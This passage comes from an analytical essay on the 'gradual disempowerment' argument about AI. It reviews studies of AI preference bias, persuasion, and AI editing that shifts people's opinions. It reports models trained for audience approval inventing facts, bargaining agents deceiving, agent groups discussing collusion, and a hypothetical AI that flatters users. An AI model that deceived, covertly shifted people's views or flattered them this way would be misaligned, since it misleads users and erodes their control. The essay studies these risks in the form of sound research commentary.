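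*AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), which Kulveit co-wrote, tested for such a difference. The researchers collected 109 product descriptions, 100 abstracts of scientific papers and 250 film summaries, all written by people. Five language models wrote their own versions. The same models then read pairs of texts, one by a human and one by a model, and recommended a product, paper or film from each pair. The researchers showed each pair in both orders, because some models tend to pick whatever comes first. Thirteen research assistants also made choices, about six for each type of text, without knowing who had written what.

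| Type of text | Models chose GPT-4's version | People chose GPT-4's version | Models chose GPT-3.5's version | People chose GPT-3.5's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Paper abstracts | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Film summaries | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

The gap between human and model preferences is largest for product descriptions, where people mostly preferred the human-written text and models mostly preferred GPT-4's. If GPT-4's descriptions were simply better, people should have preferred them too.

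Even a moderate difference in taste can change a culture if people copy whatever gets chosen. Suppose that GPT-4 wrote 10% of product descriptions, that buyers always choose between two random descriptions, and that sellers copy the winners. GPT-4's style grows from 10% to 81% of descriptions in five rounds if models do all the choosing, at the 89% rate in the table, but falls to about 2% if people do. On these figures, GPT-4's style spreads once models make a little over a quarter of the choices.

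That threshold depends on the tastes of about six people, so it could be far off. Laurito and colleagues call their human comparison preliminary. The experiment also stops after one choice, whereas in a real market a buyer who dislikes the product can return it and leave a bad review. The experiment supports the claim that AI would select differently from people, but it doesn't show that the result would be worse for them, since a shopper loses little if the same kettle comes with a blander description.

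The effect could be weaker if each model preferred its own writing, because different models would then favour different texts. Żatuchin (2026) tested this in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* by reanalysing the data. After adjusting for how attractive each model's writing was to all the others and how much each model liked AI writing in general, he found that models preferred their own text by only 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The data would almost certainly have revealed a preference of five points. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time.

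A shared taste lets a seller please every AI assistant with one style, so writers are all pushed toward the same style. Żatuchin discloses that the question bears on the company he runs, which measures how AI systems describe brands. The data also covers only models from 2024 or earlier.

Evidence from hiring points the other way. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, had models screen résumés and found that the models preferred résumés they had written to those written by humans or other models. The bias against human-written résumés was 68% to 88%, according to the abstract as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025). Whether models favour their own writing may therefore depend on the task. In both studies, however, people who wrote without AI did worse, which gives them a reason to start using it.

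### What models do to a message they pass on

Culture also changes when people retell things. Psychologists have long studied this with a version of the game of telephone, in which each person repeats what the last one said. Researchers now run the game with language models to test whether AI would pass on human ideas accurately or systematically change them.

In *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024), a story passed through a chain of 50 AI agents. It changed in bursts, with long periods in which the agents copied it almost unchanged. From the 14th agent to the 41st, the story stayed close to one type. The researchers thought this type might be an "attractor", a form that retellings drift towards and rarely leave. One chain cannot show whether other stories would drift towards the same form.

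*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) passed human-written texts through 50 rounds with six models and three kinds of instruction. Loose instructions pulled the texts more strongly towards attractors than strict ones did. This matters for the disempowerment argument because people give AI loose instructions whenever they ask it to write something "inspired by" what they have read.

An experiment's instructions can also create its result. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a study of whether simulated societies of models are valid, repeated an earlier rumour experiment using chains of fifteen agents. In one version, the researchers removed every instruction about accuracy and told the agents only to relay the message. Telling agents to be accurate tests how well they follow instructions, but shows little about how they would otherwise treat a rumour.

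Chains made entirely of models leave out the people who would normally object that a story has changed. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use. Researchers asked a small Google model, Gemma 3 12B, to improve the writing in people's posts on controversial subjects, including 400 posts about feminism. The model also shifted the opinions they expressed on every subject tested, in favour of the subject each time except for atheism.

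The models' stated views would not have predicted this. When asked about atheism, models gave positive answers, but their edits tended to make people's posts more hostile to it. As the researchers put more conservative text before the request, the shift in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed, so the edits may partly reflect a prediction of what the user wants to hear. If that prediction is accurate, AI editing might push people further towards the opinions they already have rather than towards the model's.

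The people whose posts Gemma edited had no chance to read the new version and reject it. Some would have noticed the change, but someone who has asked for help with grammar may not check whether the argument has changed. A small shift could matter if millions of people use the same few models to edit their writing, although nobody has measured how much of the shift would remain after they corrected the edits.

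### Speed and the number of claims

Faster cultural change could be harmful even if AI favoured exactly the ideas that people like. Kulveit and colleagues compare a society's learned resistance to a harmful idea or product to antibodies, which take time to develop. For example, about 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, the year after the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer. That share took more than half a century to fall below 12%. AI might produce new cultural products as harmful as cigarettes every few weeks, which would leave society far less time to develop resistance to each one.

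The best evidence on speed comes from contests between AI and skilled human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first study, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after talking to either an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them former world champions, who chose the policies, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's ratings 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the humans did.

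The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at each point in their earlier conversations, but the debaters still lost. When the AI had to write messages as short and as slowly as theirs, it no longer did better than them. It had been writing 294 words at a time in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. At full speed, the AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when slowed down.

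This supports the part of the argument about speed more directly than anything else in the literature. The AI won by saying more in the same time, and there was no sign that it had found a hidden psychological weakness. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with 76,977 people and 19 models, reached a similar conclusion. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. Instructing the models to use facts and evidence worked better than instructing them to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values.

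Most of the effect had worn off when the 2026 team contacted people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect, initially 7.3 points, was no longer detectable. In a separate test, the AI and professional fundraisers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised about 21p more per person and the fundraisers about 7p more. Four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

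A single conversation therefore changes people only slightly in the long run. But a culture consists of repeated messages, and if someone talks to the same AI every day, the effect may never have time to fade. None of these experiments followed people through months of daily conversations.

The experiments also did not include the competition for attention that limits persuasion elsewhere. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to take part, and the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, far longer than most people would choose to argue with a machine about a policy. No second AI argued the other side. Comparisons with human persuaders can be uneven too. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a survey experiment with 12,988 people, chatbots moved opinion on immigration by 0.203 scale points and human advocates by 0.135, but the humans appeared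 only in a video of 30 to 60 seconds and could not reply to participants.

People also chose which side the AI argued for in all of these studies. If a government or a rich donor does the same in real life, the result is power concentration. For people as a whole to lose control of culture, AI would have to push ideas that nobody chose, as Gemma did when it edited posts. The persuasion experiments show how effectively AI could promote such ideas.

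### Rewards for sales, votes and clicks

Competition could also determine the direction of change. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over an audience. This tested part of the gradual disempowerment paper's fourth claim, that AI may follow bad incentives more effectively than people did. "Moloch" comes from an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander and refers to competition that leaves everyone worse off.

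El and Zou used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and three tasks: selling a product, campaigning for a candidate and writing a social media post about a news story. Each model wrote two messages from the same facts, with instructions to stay truthful. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of twenty people, who each commented on the messages and picked one. El and Zou then trained the model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content.

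The table gives the share of messages with each problem before and after training with text feedback.

| Task and problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
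| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates went up. One trained model invented a silicone case for a watch, and another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. These are real failures by models instructed to be truthful, but most of the increases are small. El and Zou stress the relative changes, such as a 188.6% rise in Qwen's social media disinformation, from 1.7% to 4.8%. They also report a 57% rise in misrepresentation under the simpler training method, which is about five more misleading pitches across 1,024 test products.

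The link between winning and deceiving is also weaker than the title implies. Qwen misrepresented products more often after training, but its sales barely rose. Llama won more social media contests while spreading less disinformation. El and Zou's abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, but the first figure comes from Llama and the second from Qwen. Llama's gain in votes came with a 26.2% rise in disinformation, so using its figures for both would have supported much the same conclusion.

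Real people shown pairs of sales pitches preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. But they only had to say which pitch would make them more likely to buy. They never received the product, so they couldn't discover, for example, that a watch case was made of a different material than the pitch claimed. The simulated audience couldn't check facts either. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish invented claims. Companies that depend on repeat customers or fear lawsuits also have reasons to be honest that the experiment left out.

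The larger gap is that El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones, while the fourth claim is about how AI compares with the people who do the work now. Human advertisers and politicians also exaggerate, so an experiment would have to put human copywriters under the same pressure to show that AI follows bad incentives more effectively than they do.

Later work has found that AI agents deceive in other competitive settings too. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found strategic deception in agents trained to bargain, and warned that it could appear wherever developers train agents to make as much money as possible. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents bidding for work deceived by default, and repeated interaction made them deceive more. Explicit permission to deceive made GPT-5 fabricate more but did not help it win more often.

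The persuasion experiments better explain why accuracy suffers. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues had a second model pick the most persuasive of a chatbot's possible replies. On open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. One version of GPT-4o became more persuasive when told to use facts and evidence, but the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Telling a model to make things up, however, did not make it more persuasive. The inaccuracy seems to have been a side effect of making so many claims.

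This side effect may be avoidable. Training the open models on the most persuasive past conversations made their claims about 5 points more accurate without making them less persuasive, so a company could probably make its model more truthful without losing much persuasiveness. But people in the 2026 study gave companies little reason to do so, because their sense that a persuader had lied to them was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false.

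### Whether the audience stays in charge

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, a non-profit that studies the transition to advanced AI, doubts that people would lose control of culture while they still had most of the money. He thinks they would pay for AI systems that were good for them and avoid those that were not. Even ideas that spread mainly among AI systems would do badly if they hurt people, because people would stop paying for the systems that carried them.

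Kulveit replied that this treats people's preferences as fixed, as economists usually do, when culture largely determines them. Whoever makes most of the culture therefore shapes consumers' preferences. *Gradual Disempowerment* makes the same point in a footnote, which says that the modern Western belief in individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier societies. Kulveit also argued that money gives little protection against influence. His example was anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan, whose owners have almost no economic power but, he believes, affect what Elon Musk thinks.

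Davidson answered that people would own the AI systems that produce culture, and so would still control what shapes their preferences. Duvenaud was unconvinced, because people already produce clickbait for money. Ownership helps only if the owners want something other than the highest return, and he expected them to be shareholders in companies that compete for attention, with no plan for what the audience should come to believe.

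Another participant in the debate made a stronger case for Davidson's side. Louis XVI's court read Voltaire, who mocked it, because few writers who flattered the court were as witty. With AI, a small budget might be enough to produce content as entertaining as anyone could want. Groups that support human interests could then compete with much richer opponents, and people could choose the content they found more appealing. But people would have to be able to find that content, which depends on whoever controls the feed or assistant that recommends it.

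Davidson's argument also relies on people buying what they want to exist, and social media is a counterexample. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much money they would need to give up TikTok for four weeks. On average, students wanted about $59 if other students kept using it, but would have paid $28 to have everyone at their university, themselves included, give it up together. They used TikTok partly because other students did, so people can have plenty of money and still support a product they wish nobody used.

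The students at least knew that they would prefer a world without TikTok. Kulveit's reply raises the possibility that a culture could remove that knowledge. This is a problem for his own paper, which defines societal alignment by what people want. If AI-made culture led people to want only what it already gave them, it would be perfectly aligned by that definition. Kulveit and colleagues respond that one can still judge how a culture affects people's welfare. That requires a standard of welfare that doesn't depend on what people currently say they want. People's health or their ability to leave could be such a standard, but the paper doesn't choose one.

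## How changes in economy, culture and state could reinforce each other

Davidson expects people to keep control of culture because they will keep their money. But keeping it depends on a state that protects their property or taxes machine owners for their benefit, and what the state does depends partly on what voters believe. Kulveit and colleagues' fifth claim is about these connections.

The claim has three parts. Influence between the economy, culture and the state can harm people as easily as it helps them. When people use one of these systems to correct another, they come to rely more on the one doing the correcting. Companies, ministries and newsrooms also have much the same incentive to replace people, so the system that people turn to for help may be weakening too.

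### Influence in both directions

The economy, culture and the state can each act on the other two, which gives six channels. An appendix to the longer version of the paper sets these out, and the table pairs each one with everyday examples of help and harm.

| Channel | Helping people | Harming people |
|---|---|---|
| Economy to state | Taxes on business pay for hospitals | A company lobbies against safety rules |
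| Economy to culture | Sales let a newspaper criticise the government | Advertisers pay to make a harmful product fashionable |
| State to economy | Inspectors close a dangerous factory | Ministers protect a favoured firm from competition |
| State to culture | Schools teach children to read | Censors hide a famine |
| Culture to economy | Shoppers boycott goods made by forced labour | Managers replace staff because it looks modern |
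| Culture to state | Public anger forces a corrupt minister out | Voters come to accept persecution of a minority |

Kulveit and colleagues use tobacco lobbying as an example of economic power influencing the state. In the United States, cigarette companies used money from sales to influence culture as well as to lobby, and both protected their sales. In 1954, after researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer, the companies disputed the evidence in advertisements in more than 400 newspapers. In 1965, Congress required a mild warning on cigarette packets but barred regulators for several years from requiring one in advertisements.

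This loop eventually weakened. Cigarette advertising ended on American television and radio in 1971, and in 1998 tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. But tobacco was one industry among many, and most businesses had no stake in smoking. If most of a country's profits came from AI, far fewer rich and powerful people would have a reason to oppose AI companies.

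The settlement also gave the states a financial interest in the companies they had sued, because the payments rise and fall with cigarette sales. In 2003, an Illinois court ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict, and the company warned that it might miss its next payment to the states. The attorneys general of more than thirty states, who had good reasons to want the money, then asked for a smaller bond.

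### Living on a payment from the state

The central case in the disempowerment argument is a much larger version of this problem. Suppose wages collapse, and the government taxes the owners of AI and pays everyone an income. In the earlier example of twenty households, a 58% tax on capital income restored every household's previous income, so the policy succeeds completely by that measure.

A nurse who used to earn her living from a hospital that needed her now depends on payments from a government that may need neither her work nor her taxes. She can still vote and protest, but she has no work or taxes to withhold. The owners of AI have a reason to want lower taxes and the money to campaign for them. If they succeed and the payments shrink, people who live on them have less money to fight the next cut.

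Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that many citizens would become "full-time activists", because they could get ahead only by persuading the government to pay their group more. He also expected culture to turn against them, because the resources that support one person might instead run a great many virtual beings that seemed more sympathetic and morally better. Supporting ordinary humans could then come to look irresponsible. This second prediction is far more speculative, since it requires both convincing virtual beings and a public willing to rank them above its own children.

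Alaska is a mild example of the first. Since 1982, the state has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016, the governor vetoed about half of the money for it, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year. Legislators have regularly fought over the size of the dividend ever since. The case is evidence that such payments are easy to cut, but Alaskans still have jobs, votes and a dividend, so it isn't evidence that a state would let people starve.

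In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson suggested a way to make people less dependent on yearly decisions. The government would give everyone money from taxes on AI, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. Confiscating shares from millions of named owners would probably be harder than reducing a payment. But shares have value only if courts and police enforce ownership, so people would still depend on the state, though less often.

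Kulveit thinks that many objections to the paper only move the problem from one system to another. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* (2025), he described how this happens in his own conversations. People who hear that workers will lose their income reply that the state will redistribute. If he says that the state may stop caring, they point to culture and democratic institutions, and if he says that culture may drift, they suggest an economic or political fix. He grants that each reply is reasonable on its own, but argues that the falling need for people weakens every system they name.

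If three safeguards each have a one-in-five chance of failing, all three fail together less than 1% of the time when their failures are unrelated, but one time in five when a single cause brings them all down. But Kulveit has not shown that the safeguards would fail together. Relying on the state to correct the economy is reasonable if there is good reason to think the state will still answer to its citizens, and people's rights have so far survived when any one kind of need for them disappeared.

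### Whether good effects could spread too

In a comment on Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, one of the 2025 paper's co-authors complained that Davidson had ignored how losses of influence in different systems can reinforce one another. Davidson seemed to expect the economy and culture to keep each other under human control, but the co-author thought the coupling "can easily go the opposite way". The co-author worried most that the public would be persuaded that people should hand power to AI as fast as possible.

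Davidson replied that the paper had left him unsure why the three systems, which start out good, would not keep one another good. He has in mind a circle in which people who own capital pay for culture that suits them, that culture helps them keep control of the state, and the state protects their capital. The co-author's comment shows that a bad circle is possible, but gives no reason to think it more likely than a good one.

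A small illustration, which is not from the paper, helps to show what the answer depends on. Let x be how far the economy has departed from its normal service to people, and y the same for the state, with positive numbers meaning worse. One period later, the departures are:

x′ = 0.9x + ky

y′ = 0.9y + kx

The 0.9 means that voters, inspectors and journalists repair a tenth of each system's departure every period, and k measures how strongly a departure in one system spills into the other. If a shock hits both systems equally, each departure is multiplied by 0.9 + k every period. When k is 0.1, spillover exactly cancels repair and the shock stays the same size. Below that the shock fades, by 5% a period when k is 0.05, and above that it grows, by 10% a period when k is 0.2.

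Improvements reinforce each other in the same way. If both systems start out better than normal and k is 0.2, they improve by a further 10% each period. Davidson is right that mutual reinforcement is not in itself a reason for pessimism, because strong links amplify the initial change whether it is good or bad.

The pessimism has to come from the shared incentive to replace people, which pushes steadily in one direction rather than acting as a single shock. If this incentive adds 1 to both departures every period, each system settles at a departure of 10 without links. When k is 0.05, each settles at 20, so even links too weak to keep a single shock from fading double the lasting damage. When k is 0.1 or more, the departures keep growing.

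The repair rate could also fall, since AI might replace the people who do the repairing. If repair slows from 10% to 5% a period, a k of 0.05 is enough to stop a shock from fading. *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* describes a similar danger, in which a self-reinforcing decline can pass a critical threshold after which the victim can no longer recover without help. Nobody has measured k or the repair rate for any real society, so the equations can clarify what the disagreement is about but cannot settle it.

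### Resistance and conflict

In these terms, Jedlička objects that Kulveit and his co-authors assumed every link spreads harm. Trouble in the economy could instead make the state serve people better, because angry voters would demand it. In the next table, the economy starts with a departure of 10, the state starts with none, and the links have strength 0.2. In the last two columns, harm in the economy improves the state. Negative numbers mean better than normal.

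| Period | Economy, harm spreads | State, harm spreads | Economy, state pushes back | State, state pushes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 9.0 | −2.0 |
| 3 | 8.4 | 4.9 | 6.2 | −4.8 |
| 5 | 8.9 | 7.2 | 3.1 | −5.9 |
| 10 | 13.1 | 12.8 | −2.6 | −3.6 |

Reversing the effect of one link turns a runaway decline into a recovery, even though both links are as strong as before. Leaving out resistance could therefore change the forecast from recovery to runaway decline.

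Jedlička thinks that expectations alone could set off this resistance. People who believe that AI will take their livelihoods may act on that belief whether or not it is true, just as depositors who believe that a bank will fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money. If companies blame layoffs on AI and the public believes them, that belief matters politically even when the real cause was a bad business decision. He uses "social singularity" to mean the point at which such reactions are strong enough to redirect AI. A warning about disempowerment could then help prevent it.

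His examples include the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023. He also mentions hunger strikes and attempts to sabotage AI by corrupting its training data. He thinks the professionals AI displaces may organise better than earlier workers did. They could face an opposing bloc of "AI-loyalists", people whose jobs and investments depend on AI.

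The two best-known cases of workers resisting automation had very different results. Britain's Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime in 1812, and the government sent thousands of troops against the Luddites. Hollywood writers struck for 148 days in 2023, and the studios agreed not to make them use AI and to disclose any AI-generated material they give writers. The writers had leverage because the studios needed scripts, and they will have less if AI learns to write good ones. Resistance of this kind works best early, while employers still depend on the people resisting.

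Kulveit and colleagues expect protest to weaken as states use AI to watch for unrest and need fewer people who might refuse orders. There is some evidence that protest was becoming less effective before today's AI. Chenoweth reported in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) that about 65% of nonviolent revolutions succeeded in the 1990s, but fewer than 34% after 2010. She attributed this partly to governments monitoring online organising, but also to movements being smaller and relying on marches more than strikes. Movements could therefore reverse some of the decline themselves.

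Commenters on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* used the history of kings to debate how quietly people would lose power. Kulveit had pointed out that Britain still collects taxes in the King's name, though the King has almost no say in them. Another commenter objected that monarchs did not lose power gradually and unnoticed. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, James II lost his throne, and later British kings gave way peacefully with those examples in mind. The objection supports Jedlička's point about conflict, but the monarchs who fought back lost. Jedlička accepts that resistance can fail and that a suppressed revolt may strengthen the existing order for decades.

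He also doubts the 2025 paper's description of disempowerment as "global and permanent", because countries are adopting AI under very different institutions. The European Union has stronger labour protection and social insurance than the United States, and China's Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI. A country that kept people in important roles would be a refuge for people elsewhere and a working example for other countries.

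*Gradual Disempowerment*'s main reply to the idea that a country could keep people in their roles is that competition would force it to follow its rivals. That pressure is much stronger on armies than on courts, schools or care homes, so it might reduce human roles unevenly and leave some in place for a long time.

### Finding out which loops are stronger

Earlier economic shocks give a rough idea of how well the state corrects the economy. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared American areas with more and less exposure to competition from Chinese imports. Government payments rose in the areas that lost factory jobs, but replaced only a small part of the lost earnings. The United States put broad tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, long after most of the damage. The state responded weakly and late, even while it still needed its citizens' work and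 taxes. Researchers could make the same comparison for areas where AI displaces workers, and check whether support grows or shrinks as more people need it.

The influence of money on politics is easiest to see where AI companies and most voters want different laws. If the companies win more of these contests as their profits grow, harm is spreading from the economy to the state. If their growing wealth instead leads governments to pass and enforce stricter laws, the correcting loop is stronger than the harmful one. Comparing countries that adopt AI at different speeds can similarly test the effect of competition, by showing whether slower governments keep their protections or abandon them to catch up.

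Davidson thinks that the leaders of a few companies and states, with honest AI advisers, could agree to stop a process that threatened them all. The co-author who criticised his post doubted this, partly because there is no clearly correct way to divide the gains from cooperating. Agreements between powerful actors that hold even when one side could gain by breaking them would be evidence for Davidson's view.

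Economic data alone could be misleading. In the first two columns of the table, the economy improves for three periods while the state steadily gets worse, and then the economy starts to decline too. Anyone watching only wages and household incomes during those three periods would see a recovery. The early signs of trouble would be in the state, where payments might stop keeping up with prices or courts might rule against the government less often.

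## Whether AI that does what it is told would prevent disempowerment

Davidson hopes that leaders with honest AI advisers could stop a harmful process. Whether they could depends on how much protection obedient AI would give. If AI systems did what people asked, people could presumably ask them to prevent disempowerment. But Kulveit and colleagues wrote that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is "not sufficient", because society can drift away from what people want while each system follows its own local goals.

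This can mean three different things:

1. AI that does what it is told does not guarantee a society that serves people.
2. Most people could lose their influence despite such AI, while a few keep control.
3. Everyone could lose influence despite such AI, including the heads of the largest companies and states.

Several of the paper's critics accept that a few people could end up with most of the power, but dispute that everyone would lose power.

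### Good advice and bad results

Suppose ten fishing companies share a bay, and each asks an AI whether to add a boat. The boat would earn its owner 2 but thin out the fish, which would cost each of the ten companies 0.5. Each AI correctly tells its owner that the boat will bring a net gain of 1.5. All ten companies add a boat, and each gains 2, loses 5 and ends up 3 worse off, even though every AI did what its owner asked.

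A good adviser would also suggest that the companies agree on a limit. But each company could still gain 1.5 by breaking the agreement, so they would need someone to enforce it. In the discussion under *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a blog post about the paper, one of the co-authors wrote that even fully aligned personal AI representatives wouldn't necessarily solve such problems in people's favour. Some critics disagree, including one who argued that an AI built as an extension of its user, like a prosthetic leg, would prevent gradual disempowerment.

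Fishing communities have protected some stocks and ruined others, and they had human advisers in both cases. AI might make it easier to negotiate limits and detect cheating, or it might help each company find more fish. Whether the AI obeys doesn't determine which happens.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, gives an example that involves no competition. Software sends police to areas with more recorded crime. Officers observe more crime in the areas they patrol more often, and the software learns from their reports and sends still more police there. Ensign and colleagues, whose 2018 study he cites, showed that this loop can run out of control even if officers accurately record the crime they see.

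Großmann also argues that AI systems that are individually aligned may not be aligned as a group. He cites Shen and colleagues, who built organisations out of models trained to follow Anthropic's written principles for Claude. The organisations were better than single models at reaching business goals but did worse on ethical criteria. Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a shared goal and let them talk privately. The agents sometimes pursued conflicting goals and performed worse as a group, although agents that discussed colluding did not always do so.

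Großmann concedes that none of these studies showed that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The groups may have exposed faults that the individual models already had. The studies also measured ethics and teamwork, and provide little evidence about whether people lose influence.

The earlier example of a tobacco company with a faithful AI still shows that obedient AI does not guarantee a good society. But that claim is weak, because aligned AI could prevent most disempowerment, just as seat belts prevent many deaths without guaranteeing that a driver will survive a crash.

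### Whom the AI serves

Much of the dispute comes from different meanings of "aligned". Kulveit uses it to describe AI that does what its developer wants and approves of, and that handles conflicts between those wants in a way that is not egregiously bad. He thinks everyone could lose influence even if AI met this standard. He agrees that the danger would disappear if "aligned" meant doing what humanity would want with more knowledge and longer thought, but such AI would solve the problem by definition.

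Davidson answered that if AI met Kulveit's standard, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI. Another commenter pointed out that AI this well aligned would presumably not seek power either, so both dangers would shrink. Comparing them fairly requires assuming the same quality of alignment for both.

The definition also doesn't specify whose wishes count. Suppose a benefits office has refused a woman's claim, and she asks the office's AI whether she can appeal.

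| The AI serves | What it might do | Who can change its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant | Find the mistake in the refusal and draft an appeal | The claimant |
| The company that built it | Help, but only in ways the company allows | The company |
| The minister | Discourage appeals until after the election | The minister |
| The agency | Apply the rules and meet its target for closing cases | Whoever can change the rules and targets |

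All four systems do what they are told, but only the first is sure to take her side.

In a discussion of the paper, Kulveit doubted that today's AI systems are aligned to individual people, and said that nobody was seriously aiming for this. OpenAI's current target gives users real influence over its models, within limits that the company sets. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which it published in October 2026, makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation of how its models should behave. Models should ordinarily treat people's instructions as the clearest sign of what they value, but must also stay within OpenAI's firm boundaries and accept human oversight.

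Such boundaries are necessary, since some users want help with crimes. Kulveit imagined how they could also stop an AI from helping a user avoid disempowerment. When the user asks how to avoid it, the AI replies that the government needs massive reform, but that it can't advise on anything that might destabilise the government, because this would be illegal and other AI systems are watching. It offers mental health advice instead. The story is a caricature, because most campaigning for reform is legal in a democracy, but it would be much closer to the truth in a country that bans opposition parties.

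### Institutions without anyone in charge

Kulveit expects AI systems inside institutions to serve the institution rather than the person nominally in charge. He thinks human leaders already largely serve their institutions. A chief executive has some freedom to pursue personal aims but mostly has to keep the company growing, and a prime minister has to maintain the power of the state. In return, leaders get status, money and part of the power. An AI trained to run a ministry well might learn the ministry's aims from its rules, targets and past decisions, and treat the minister as one more influence to manage.

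His example is again the British tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. It descends from organisations that began collecting customs in about the thirteenth century, when kings had a large say in these taxes and could spend the money. Today the King's role is nominal. In his interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud likewise asked how kings went from owning everything to being figureheads who captured only a small part of the wealth around them.

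The example shows that a person can keep a title for centuries after losing the power that came with it. But the King's power over taxes passed to other people, in Parliament and the ministries, who can change the tax rates this year. To support the claim that everyone could lose influence, Kulveit would need an example of a tax office that no person could redirect.

He argued that AI could produce one. If a government's AI systems serve the state in general, he thinks officials will end up approving decisions they have no real power to change. If the systems serve one person, such as the US president, the result is a personal dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would resist.

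Davidson asked why office-holders would let the first of these happen, since they could foresee it and change the AI's goals. He also asked why an AI that served the state would ignore the state's formal duties, such as protecting its citizens.

A government could also divide authority over AI as it now divides authority over civil servants. Civil servants follow a minister's lawful instructions, refuse unlawful ones and accept court rulings, while legislators can change the law that binds them all. If AI systems had the same duties, several groups of people could redirect them. Kulveit's concern would still apply if these people approved whatever the AI proposed, but they would be failing to pay attention or to understand, and could still say no.

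Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher and persistent critic of the paper, agreed that there would be trouble if every AI pursued some organisation's written mission as literally as it could, but he doubts that people would set AI up this way. Shareholders and board members would be giving away their own power, and he thinks most are too shrewd to do that. People do sometimes limit their own power, as legislators did when they made central banks independent of elected governments. But the legislators usually kept the power to change the law, which supports Greenblatt's view that people who hand over decisions try to keep the ability to take them back.

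### AI as an adviser

In the discussion under the online version of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, Greenblatt doubted that this kind of disempowerment was plausible if developers could align individual AI systems at little extra cost. His basic reason was that people would ask an honest AI what was likely to happen before adopting a new way of running a company or government. If it predicted that they would lose all their power, they would choose something else.

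David Krueger, another of the paper's co-authors, thought this would be too slow. He argued that once AI can simulate a human meeting in seconds, an organisation that waits days or weeks for people to make a thoughtful decision will fail. Greenblatt replied that he did not expect people to approve each decision. An AI could run the whole company, as long as the owners sometimes asked whether the arrangement still served them. Asking would take very little time, so competition is a poor reason to expect owners not to do it.

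A better reason for doubt is that people often ignore good advice. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, suggested a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom": if people lack wisdom, an AI that satisfies their preferences will not create it. For example, a factory owner may want both higher profits this year and a say in the company's future. Which plan the owner prefers will depend on which wish the AI emphasizes when it describes the plans. If the owner would rather not think about the future, an AI that respects this wish is still following the owner's preferences, even if the owner later regrets the result.

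Developers could train AI to give more weight to wishes that people would stand by after careful thought. Byrnes noted three problems with this. The people who decide how to train and use AI may not be wise. Working out which wishes should count most is a hard philosophical problem. Finally, an AI that tries to make its users wiser is manipulating them by design, so they are not really in control, and its developers would have to get it right the first time. He was undecided, and could also imagine that whoever built the most powerful AI would be unusually wise.

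Davidson tried to make the strongest case for disempowerment in a world where developers know how to align AI. In his version, companies could sell truthful AI but find that customers prefer AI that flatters them and their political side. Sales depend on pleasing customers today, so the AI stops giving warnings about the distant future. Governments also want AI that makes their competitive policies look reasonable. Eventually, companies persuade themselves that their AI is honest, and even the companies' owners have no truthful adviser left.

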